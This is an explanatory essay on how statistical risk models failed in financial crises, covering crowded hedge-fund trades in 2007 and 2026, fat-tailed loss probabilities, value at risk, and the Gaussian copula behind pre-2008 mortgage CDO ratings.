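Suppose ten funds hold the same shares, each with $100 million of capital and $800 million of positions, half bought and half shorted. One fund closes down, which moves every price by 1% against the other nine. Each loses $8 million, or 8% of its capital. If each then closes enough positions to restore its 8 to 1 ratio of positions to capital, and does so again after every further loss, prices move by almost 3% in total and each fund loses about 21%. With four other funds instead of nine, each would lose about 11%. The loss depends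 on how many funds hold the same positions, and price records from quieter times don't show that number.

The evidence for a forced sale is circumstantial but strong. The losses fell mainly on one type of fund, the overall market did not fall with them at first, and prices recovered within days, which fits a rush to sell better than bad news about the companies. In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual trades to date the selling. Their simulations point to a brief burst from 10.45 to 11.30 am on 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 pm. From 8 August, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares temporarily withdrew, which made the losses worse. Khandani and Lo call these findings conjectures, and they do not identify the seller.

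The simulated strategy had suffered no comparable loss in August 1998, when LTCM was collapsing, so anyone who had tested it on that crisis would have concluded that it was safe. One explanation for the difference is that by 2007 many more funds were trading this way with borrowed money.

### How rare is a 25-standard-deviation day?

Goldman Sachs had to put $2 billion of its own money into one of its computer-driven funds, which had lost about 30% in a week. Its finance chief, David Viniar, told the *Financial Times* that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

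The table compares how often losses of various sizes should occur under the bell curve and under a fat-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same standard deviation. It assumes 252 independent trading days a year. Under the t distribution, doubling the size of a large loss makes it about eight times rarer, which is roughly what studies of share prices have found. The chance of a loss of at least k standard deviations under this distribution is (1/π) × (arctan(1/k) − k/(1 + k²)), with the angle in radians.

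| Daily loss of at least | Bell curve | Fat-tailed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 standard deviations | Once in 14,000 years | Once in 2½ years |
| 10 standard deviations | Once in 5 × 10²⁰ years | Once in 19 years |
| 25 standard deviations | Once in 10¹³⁵ years | Once in 290 years |

Under the bell curve, a 25-standard-deviation loss in one day would be extremely unlikely even over the age of the universe, about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years. Such a loss is therefore evidence that the model is wrong rather than evidence of bad luck. After one such day, even someone who started out a million times more confident in the bell curve than in the fat-tailed distribution should favour the fat-tailed one by more than 10¹²⁶ to 1.

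Losses of 25 standard deviations "several days in a row" rule out this fat-tailed model too. If days are independent, it would produce three such losses in a row about once in 1.6 trillion years. Either the days were not independent or the standard deviation was wrong. If the true standard deviation that week was ten times Goldman's estimate, these were 2.5-standard-deviation moves, and only the low estimate needs a special explanation.

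A fund could not easily have discovered the error by checking its VaR. A loss of more than 2.33 standard deviations happens on 1.0% of days under the bell curve and on 1.4% under the fat-tailed distribution, or about two and a half days a year compared with three and a half. Even if losses exceed a 1% VaR about as often as they should, that is almost no evidence about losses ten times as large.

### Mandelbrot's and Taleb's objections

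In 1963, long before VaR, Benoit Mandelbrot argued from cotton prices that extreme moves were so common that the standard deviation of price changes might not exist. In such a market, estimates of it never stabilize as data accumulate, because a new extreme eventually outweighs all the earlier data. Most later studies of shares have found extreme moves rare enough for a standard deviation to exist, but common enough that a few extreme days still dominate any estimate of it.

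Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, argued in the 1990s and later in *The Black Swan* (2007) that nobody can estimate the probability of very rare events from a limited record, and that VaR figures do harm by giving people the confidence to borrow more. He would rather limit how much a firm can lose if its estimates are wrong. In a 1997 debate with Taleb, Philippe Jorion defended VaR as a useful, if imprecise, measure of ordinary risk. Jorion later attributed LTCM's collapse mainly to bad estimates and too much concentration, while Taleb thought the mistake was relying on such estimates at all.

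Defenders of statistical limits have proposed, among other improvements, letting volatility change over time, since large moves tend to cluster. The GARCH formula for share indices given earlier would have raised the simulated strategy's expected standard deviation from 0.52% to 0.57% after 7 August 2007 and to 0.84% after 8 August. The loss on Thursday 9 August would then have been 3.4 standard deviations instead of 5.5, which is unusual but believable. The loss on Wednesday 8 August would still have been 5.0 standard deviations, because such a model raises its estimate only after a shock has begun.

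Adjusting positions to volatility can also cause selling. If measured volatility doubles, a bank at its VaR limit has to halve its positions, and so do other banks with similar limits. *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk* (Jorion, 2007) examines the worry that VaR systems make banks trade alike.

Extreme-value theory is another improvement. It ignores ordinary days and fits a curve only to the largest losses. Beyond a high threshold u, many distributions follow approximately this rule:

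chance of a loss above x = chance of a loss above u × (u/x)^α

If a fund loses more than $10 million on 1% of days and α is 3, it will lose more than $50 million on 0.008% of days, or about once in 50 years. This estimate is far more realistic than one based on the bell curve. But 1,000 days of data contain only about ten losses above $10 million, so the standard error of α is roughly 3/√10, or 0.95, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 4.9. The expected frequency of a $50 million loss therefore ranges from once in two or three years to once in a thousand years, which supports Taleb on this point.

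Another fault of VaR is that it gives the loss a fund will exceed on 1% of days, but not by how much. Expected shortfall addresses this by measuring the average loss on the worst 1% of days. Suppose a trade earns $1 million on 99.4% of days and loses $100 million on the rest. Its 1% VaR is zero, because it loses money on fewer than 1% of days, but its expected shortfall is about $60 million. Moving from the bell curve to the fat-tailed distribution above raises the 1% VaR by 13% and the expected shortfall by 52%. In 2016 the Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, chose expected shortfall to replace VaR in its rules for trading risk. Expected shortfall is harder to estimate, though, because it depends on the few days a fund knows least about.

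McDonough describes stress tests as simulations of many relationships between assets going wrong at once, far beyond anything in the record, and says nobody had done this adequately for the conditions of 1998. For the portfolio of ten trades, a manager might assume that all ten lose five standard deviations on the same day, which would cost $50 million. With $147 million of capital, the fund would survive one such day but not three. The result depends on the scenario and, like the Bank of England's scenarios, comes with no probability. But a stress test can include something that has never happened, such as every other fund in the same trade selling at once.

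The first three improvements correct the shape or width of the range but are still based on past prices. They would have helped LTCM and the funds of 2007 by making them borrow less, but would not have revealed how many other funds held the same positions.

### Crowded trades in 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025, computer-driven share funds lost about 4% over roughly two months, by Goldman Sachs's estimate, partly because heavily shorted shares of weak companies rose. The losses were slow and steady, unlike those of August 2007, so funds had time to reduce their positions.

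The losses of autumn 2026 were larger and more sudden. Funds had crowded into the shares of companies that benefit from AI, including chipmakers and power suppliers. HedgeCo.Net's *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) reports Goldman data for three types of fund: those whose managers pick shares, those that use computer models, and those that combine many strategies. From the pandemic to the end of 2025, there was no day on which all three types lost more than 0.8%. In 2026 there were three such days: 4 February, 28 July and 15 October. If each type had a loss of that size on 1% of days and the three were independent, all three would have one on the same day about once in 4,000 years.

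News can also make different funds fall together, and the October losses followed an unexpectedly high US inflation figure. Market-neutral funds provide a better test because they try to earn returns that do not depend on the market. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* reports that an index of these funds lost 2.48% that month, its worst October on record, while the S&P 500 index of US shares fell by only 0.87%. Shared positions are the most likely explanation, although monthly averages cannot prove it.

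Results varied widely between firms. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026) lists losses of 2.3% at Millennium, 3.4% at Balyasny and 33% at one fund that specialized in AI, but a gain of 1.7% at Citadel's main fund. Renaissance Technologies, which trades by computer, gained 6%, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*. Using computer models therefore did not guarantee a loss.

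The selling continued into November. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses* reports that funds had cut their borrowing at the fastest pace since March. In the week to 20 November, funds lost more than 3%, their worst week since April 2025. No firm as important as LTCM is known to have needed a rescue.

Other funds' positions are easier to observe now than in 1998. Because Goldman handles many hedge funds' trades and lends to them, it could see that hedge funds had sold a group of about 100 AI-related shares on five trading days in a row. A risk manager can put such data into a stress test, but the data cover only one bank's clients and do not show which of those funds will have to sell next.

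## Mortgage securities before 2008: a missing common cause

Investors who bought American mortgage securities before 2008 misjudged house prices, which anyone could look up, whereas the hedge funds of 1998 and 2007 could not see how many other funds held the same positions. House prices had been rising for years, so loan records contained little evidence of what a fall would do to thousands of borrowers at once. House prices were a common factor, meaning one cause that affects many outcomes and so makes them correlated.

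### Cutting a pool into tranches

Banks turned mortgages into securities by pooling thousands of them and selling claims, called tranches, on the borrowers' payments. The junior tranche took the first losses, and the senior tranche lost money only after the tranches below it had lost everything. Rating agencies graded the tranches from AAA, the safest, through AA, A and BBB down to "junk".

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the effect with two bonds, each of which should pay $1 but has a 10% chance of paying nothing. The junior tranche loses its dollar if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the chance of default is 1% for the senior tranche and 19% for the junior one. Tranching leaves the total expected loss at 20 cents and only changes who bears it. With three such bonds, the most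 senior tranche has a 0.1% chance of default.

This safety depends entirely on the bonds defaulting independently. If they always default together, the senior tranche has a 10% chance of default, the same as a single bond, however many bonds are in the pool.

### One bad year in ten

Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the senior tranche is safe unless 20 or more default. If defaults are independent, the chance of 20 or more is about one in ten million.

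Now suppose the default rate depends on a hidden state, so that it is 3% in nine years out of ten and 23% in the tenth. The average is still 5% (0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23%). But the chance of 20 or more defaults is about 80% in a bad year, so the overall chance is about 8%, roughly 750,000 times higher than before.

Comparing loans two at a time would show only a weak link between defaults. If one borrower defaults, the chance that another does rises from 5% to 12%, a correlation of 0.08. A larger pool would not average out the shared risk, just as adding more traders with similar AI models did not average out their shared errors. Even with 10,000 loans, a bad year would raise the default rate to about 23%.

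### The Gaussian copula

Banks needed a formula for how strongly defaults were linked. *On Default Correlation* (Li, 2000) proposed one that became the industry standard. Li considers it unrealistic to treat defaults as independent, because more borrowers default in recessions. The method starts with each borrower's chance of default and combines these using a copula, a function that turns separate probabilities into the probability of any combination of defaults. There are many copulas, and the Gaussian copula is the one based on the bell curve.

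In the simplest version, which has one common factor, each borrower gets a score:

score = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

M is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and Z is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A borrower with a 5% chance of default defaults if their score is below −1.645, because 5% of the curve lies below that point. ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores. Only luck matters when ρ is 0, and either everyone defaults or nobody does when it is 1.

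The table shows what ρ does in a very large pool of such loans.

| ρ | Chance that at least 20% default | Default rate with a 1% chance of being exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Practically zero | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0.01% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 2.3% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 50% |

The average default rate is 5% in every row, so ρ only determines how the losses cluster. A higher ρ hurts the senior tranche but helps the junior one, because it makes it more likely that nobody defaults. One of Li's examples is a contract that pays $1 if any of five borrowers defaults within two years. It is worth 58 cents if the defaults are independent and 16 cents if they are perfectly correlated.

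### What records from a boom could not show

Li recommended taking a company's chance of default from the market price of its debt, and used the correlation between companies' asset values for ρ. Homeowners have no such market prices, so mortgage analysts relied mainly on records of past loans. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009) reports that there were essentially no records of subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit histories) from before 1998. For the most part, the databases also didn't cover any sustained fall in house prices.

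In the hidden-state example, an analyst with data for the seven years from 1998 to 2004 would have a 48% chance of seeing no bad year. If there were none, the records would show a default rate of 3% every year and no sign of correlation. The analyst would then estimate the chance of 20 or more defaults in 100 loans at about one in 50 billion, when the true figure is 8%. Data on a million loans a year would make the 3% estimate more precise but would not correct the error, because all loans made in the same year share the same state, and seven years therefore provide seven observations for estimating ρ.

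The loan records also made borrowers look safer than they were, because they tracked each loan instead of each owner. If a homeowner refinanced twice and then defaulted, the records showed two successful loans and one failure, even though the only borrower involved had defaulted.

Analysts could still learn how sensitive borrowers were to house prices by comparing cities. According to one bank's report from April 2006, prices in Greeley, Colorado, had risen by only 6% since borrowers took out their loans, and 20% of the loans were delinquent. In Bakersfield, California, prices had risen by 88% and 2% were delinquent. But such comparisons do not show how likely prices are to fall in every city at once, which mattered most for the senior tranches.

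### Securities built from other securities

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a security made by pooling and tranching other debts. Many CDOs held tranches of mortgage securities, so the same loans went through the process twice.

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5% chance of default over five years, and ρ was 0.2 within each pool. The middle tranche of each pool covered losses between 6% and 12%. They then combined the 40 middle tranches into a new CDO and divided it in the same way. The table shows the ratings, without plus and minus signs, these tranches would deserve if the bonds' true chance of default were higher.

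| Chance that a bond defaults | Middle tranche of a pool | Middle tranche of the new CDO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | BBB | AAA |
| 7.5% | B | BBB |
| 10% | CCC | Too low to rate |

At 10%, the middle tranche of a pool loses 8% of its expected value, while the middle tranche of the new CDO loses half. The simulation also understated the risk by assuming that defaults in different pools were unrelated, since real mortgage pools all depended on house prices.

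In the hidden-state example, suppose a middle tranche fails when 10 or more of its 100 loans default. If the loans are independent, its chance of failing is 2.8%. If someone then pools 100 of these tranches, the chance that 20 or more fail is less than one in 100 billion. But if the loans share a cause, 23% of them default in a bad year. Nearly every pool then has more than 10 defaults, so nearly all 100 tranches fail together. The chance that 20 or more fail is therefore about one in ten, which is roughly the chance of a bad year.

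Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), in *Collateral Damage*, traced the contents of 727 CDOs worth $641 billion, sold between 1999 and 2007. The early CDOs were diversified, but by 2006 CDOs consisted mostly of subprime mortgage securities and tranches of other CDOs. The rating agencies assumed that these securities had low correlations, and rated CDOs more favorably for buying from several issuers. But each issuer had already spread its loans across the country to earn better ratings, which made the pools more alike.

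The CDOs also reused the same securities. The 5,496 subprime tranches with BBB ratings appeared 36,901 times in the 727 CDOs, or nearly seven times each on average. This was possible partly because, instead of a security, a CDO could hold a credit default swap, a contract that pays out according to what happens to the security. As a result, $64 billion of BBB tranches became $140 billion of CDO assets.

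### Ratings and outcomes

Fitch, one of the three main rating agencies, based its CDO ratings on the history of corporate bonds. According to figures reproduced by Coval and colleagues, 0.19% of AAA bonds and 3.74% of BBB bonds had defaulted over ten years. The next table shows how various mortgage securities and CDOs performed.

| Type of security | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage securities that S&P had rated AAA, 1978–2004 | 0.07% had defaulted by the end of 2004 | Gerardi and colleagues |
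| Mortgage securities that S&P had rated BBB, 1978–2004 | 1.2% had defaulted by the end of 2004 | Gerardi and colleagues |
| Twenty BBB subprime securities, with loans from early 2007 | Average rating of CCC and a price of about 5 cents on the dollar by August 2008 | Coval and colleagues |
| CDO tranches of asset-backed securities that Moody's had rated AAA | Moody's downgraded 14% in 2007 | Coval and colleagues |
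| Senior AAA tranches of CDOs made mainly from BBB securities, 2006–07 | Expected loss of over 70% of principal, on average | Cordell and colleagues |

The first two rows show why investors trusted the ratings, but that record came almost entirely from years when national house prices were rising. Some of the other rows report downgrades or low prices rather than defaults, and a low price may partly reflect panic. The last row is the strongest evidence against the ratings, because an average loss of 70% means that tranches making up at least 70% of the total value defaulted, compared with the 0.19% that the rating implied. Some of this loss was still a forecast. Across all 727 CDOs, Cordell and colleagues expected losses of $420 billion, of which 71% had occurred by March 2011.

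AAA tranches backed directly by mortgages did far better. When Gerardi and colleagues wrote their paper, almost none had defaulted. On average, losses on a subprime pool had to exceed 23% before its AAA tranches lost anything, but losses of 8% were enough to wipe out the BBB tranches. The market prices of deals from 2005 implied losses of 17% to 22%, which would wipe out the BBB tranches and any CDO made from them without reaching the AAA tranches.

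### What the analysts expected

Gerardi and colleagues asked why so many well-informed people bought these securities. They split the growth in foreclosures into two parts:

change in foreclosures over time = sensitivity of foreclosures to house prices × change in house prices over time

Analysts could have been wrong about either part. To check the first, the researchers fitted a model to Massachusetts property records from 2000 to 2004, then gave it the actual house prices of the following years. For people who bought homes with subprime loans in 2004, the model predicted about 85% of the foreclosures by the end of 2007. For those who bought in 2005, it predicted 63%. Prices had hardly fallen in the years used to fit the model, so these predictions were extrapolations, but they still gave a clear warning of trouble.

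The researchers also read what five large banks had written at the time. In August 2005, one bank considered five possible paths for house prices. In its "meltdown" case, prices fell by 5% a year for three years and then recovered, and a typical subprime deal lost 17% of its value. Prices actually fell slightly faster than that, and the bank's loss forecast was close to what the market later implied. But the bank gave the meltdown only a 5% probability, and gave 80% to paths on which prices rose by at least 5% a year.

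Analysts at the banks wrote these figures down beforehand, which is strong evidence that they understood the danger. The figures are weaker evidence that a 5% risk of meltdown justified what investors paid. If a CDO tranche has a 70% chance of default in a meltdown, a 5% chance of meltdown alone gives it a 3.5% chance of default. By Fitch's figures, that corresponds to a rating of about BBB instead of AAA. The deals and periods do not match exactly, but even the bank's optimistic probability of meltdown was too high to be consistent with the ratings.

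Cordell and colleagues quote a 2005 report in which the investment bank Lehman Brothers warned that new BBB subprime securities might lose their ratings even without a fall in house prices, if price growth slowed to 5% a year.

S&P, unlike the banks, misjudged how sensitive mortgage losses were to house prices. In September 2005 it tested a scenario in which prices fell by 30% for half of the loans and 10% for the rest. It predicted lifetime losses of 5.8% and no downgrades of investment-grade securities (those rated BBB or higher). Analysts at another bank ran the same scenario and predicted losses more than twice as large.

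### The formula, incentives and loan standards

After the crisis, many people blamed the Gaussian copula. WordDisk's *David X Li* quotes Nassim Taleb's objection that "co-association between securities is not measurable using correlation". The hidden-state example partly supports him. A copula with a ρ of 0.25 matches the example's average default rate and the correlation between pairs of loans. But in a very large pool, the copula gives a 3% chance that at least 20% of loans default, when the true chance in the example is 10%.

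But the copula is sometimes more pessimistic than the hidden-state example. It gives almost a 1% chance of a default rate above 30%, which never happens in that example. The value of ρ matters much more than the shape of the curve. Lowering ρ from 0.25 to 0.05 makes a default rate of 20% about 300 times less likely. As with value at risk, a bell curve made the results worse, but a different curve fitted to the same calm years would have had the same problem.

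Another explanation is that people were paid to be optimistic. Issuers paid the agencies for ratings, and Coval and colleagues note that 44% of Moody's revenue in 2006 came from structured securities such as these. Calomiris (2008) blames a conflict of interest between asset managers and their clients, and argues that the agencies' unrealistic assumptions were known. Bank rules also encouraged optimism. Miller (2023), in *Regulation, CDO Exposures, and Debt Guarantees through the Financial Crisis*, notes that large US banks needed less capital if they held the highest-rated CDO tranches.

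Some of the best evidence for this view comes from the managers who chose the securities in CDOs. *The Front Men of Wall Street* (Chernenko, 2017) found that managers with no other business to protect bought low-quality securities from the bank that arranged the CDO. These securities did significantly worse than others that looked the same in the data, which suggests that somebody involved in choosing them knew, or could have known, something that wasn't in the data.

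However, many insiders also lost money. *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (Barnett-Hart, 2009) puts financial institutions' losses on CDOs of all kinds at $542 billion. According to a summary in Bet On It's *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster*, *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) argues that insiders and outsiders alike overestimated how much house prices would rise, and that "inside job" stories contradict basic facts. The losses show that the institutions did not expect a crash, but do not rule out bad incentives. A trader may earn a bonus on securities that later ruin the bank, and analysts whose employer sells mortgage securities have a reason not to examine a 5% risk too closely.

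Falling loan standards are the remaining candidate. Barnett-Hart attributes the CDOs' poor results mainly to low-quality assets from 2006 and 2007. Gerardi and colleagues agree that loans became riskier, mostly because people borrowed more relative to their homes' value, in ways investors could not easily see. But loans from 2006 defaulted more often on average than even the riskiest category of loans from 2004, so a shift towards riskier categories cannot explain the increase. Their models also predicted too few foreclosures. Either lending had become worse in ways the data did not record, or the models underestimated the effect of falling house prices, and Gerardi and colleagues say that no research has established which.

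### What a better model could have fixed

S&P's estimate of how borrowers would react to falling house prices was the most fixable error, since bank analysts made a much better one at the time. A better model could also have included house prices as a common factor and shown how much each rating depended on them.

No model could have precisely calculated the chance of a national fall in prices. In December 2005, analysts at one bank called the risk "remote" because US house prices had not fallen year on year since at least 1972. If years are independent, 33 years without a fall are consistent, at the 95% level, with any yearly chance from zero to about 9%. Suppose the bad years in the 100-loan example are years when national prices fall. The senior tranche's chance of loss is then 80% of the chance of a bad year, or between zero and 7% a year. By Fitch's yearly default rates, that range covers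 every rating from AAA to about CCC. An analyst could narrow it only with other evidence. Analysts at another bank pointed out, for instance, that inflation-adjusted prices had often fallen.

Unrecorded changes in lending were a data problem. For an investor who had only the loan files, the effect of these changes was part of the irreducible error, and the investor could at most widen a model's margin to allow for it.

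A more accurate model would not have removed the incentives either, and issuers could have exploited its remaining errors. They designed tranches to meet each agency's requirements for a rating, so they gained most from loans whose risk the agency's model underestimated. Even a model that was right on average would therefore have overrated the securities that issuers chose to create.

Better loss estimates were available but had little effect. The bank analysts who disputed S&P's loss forecast published their own figures in December 2005. In May 2006, S&P tested a harsher scenario that included a mild recession and still predicted no downgrades of A-rated securities. The bank analysts also remained optimistic about subprime securities because they did not expect house prices to fall.
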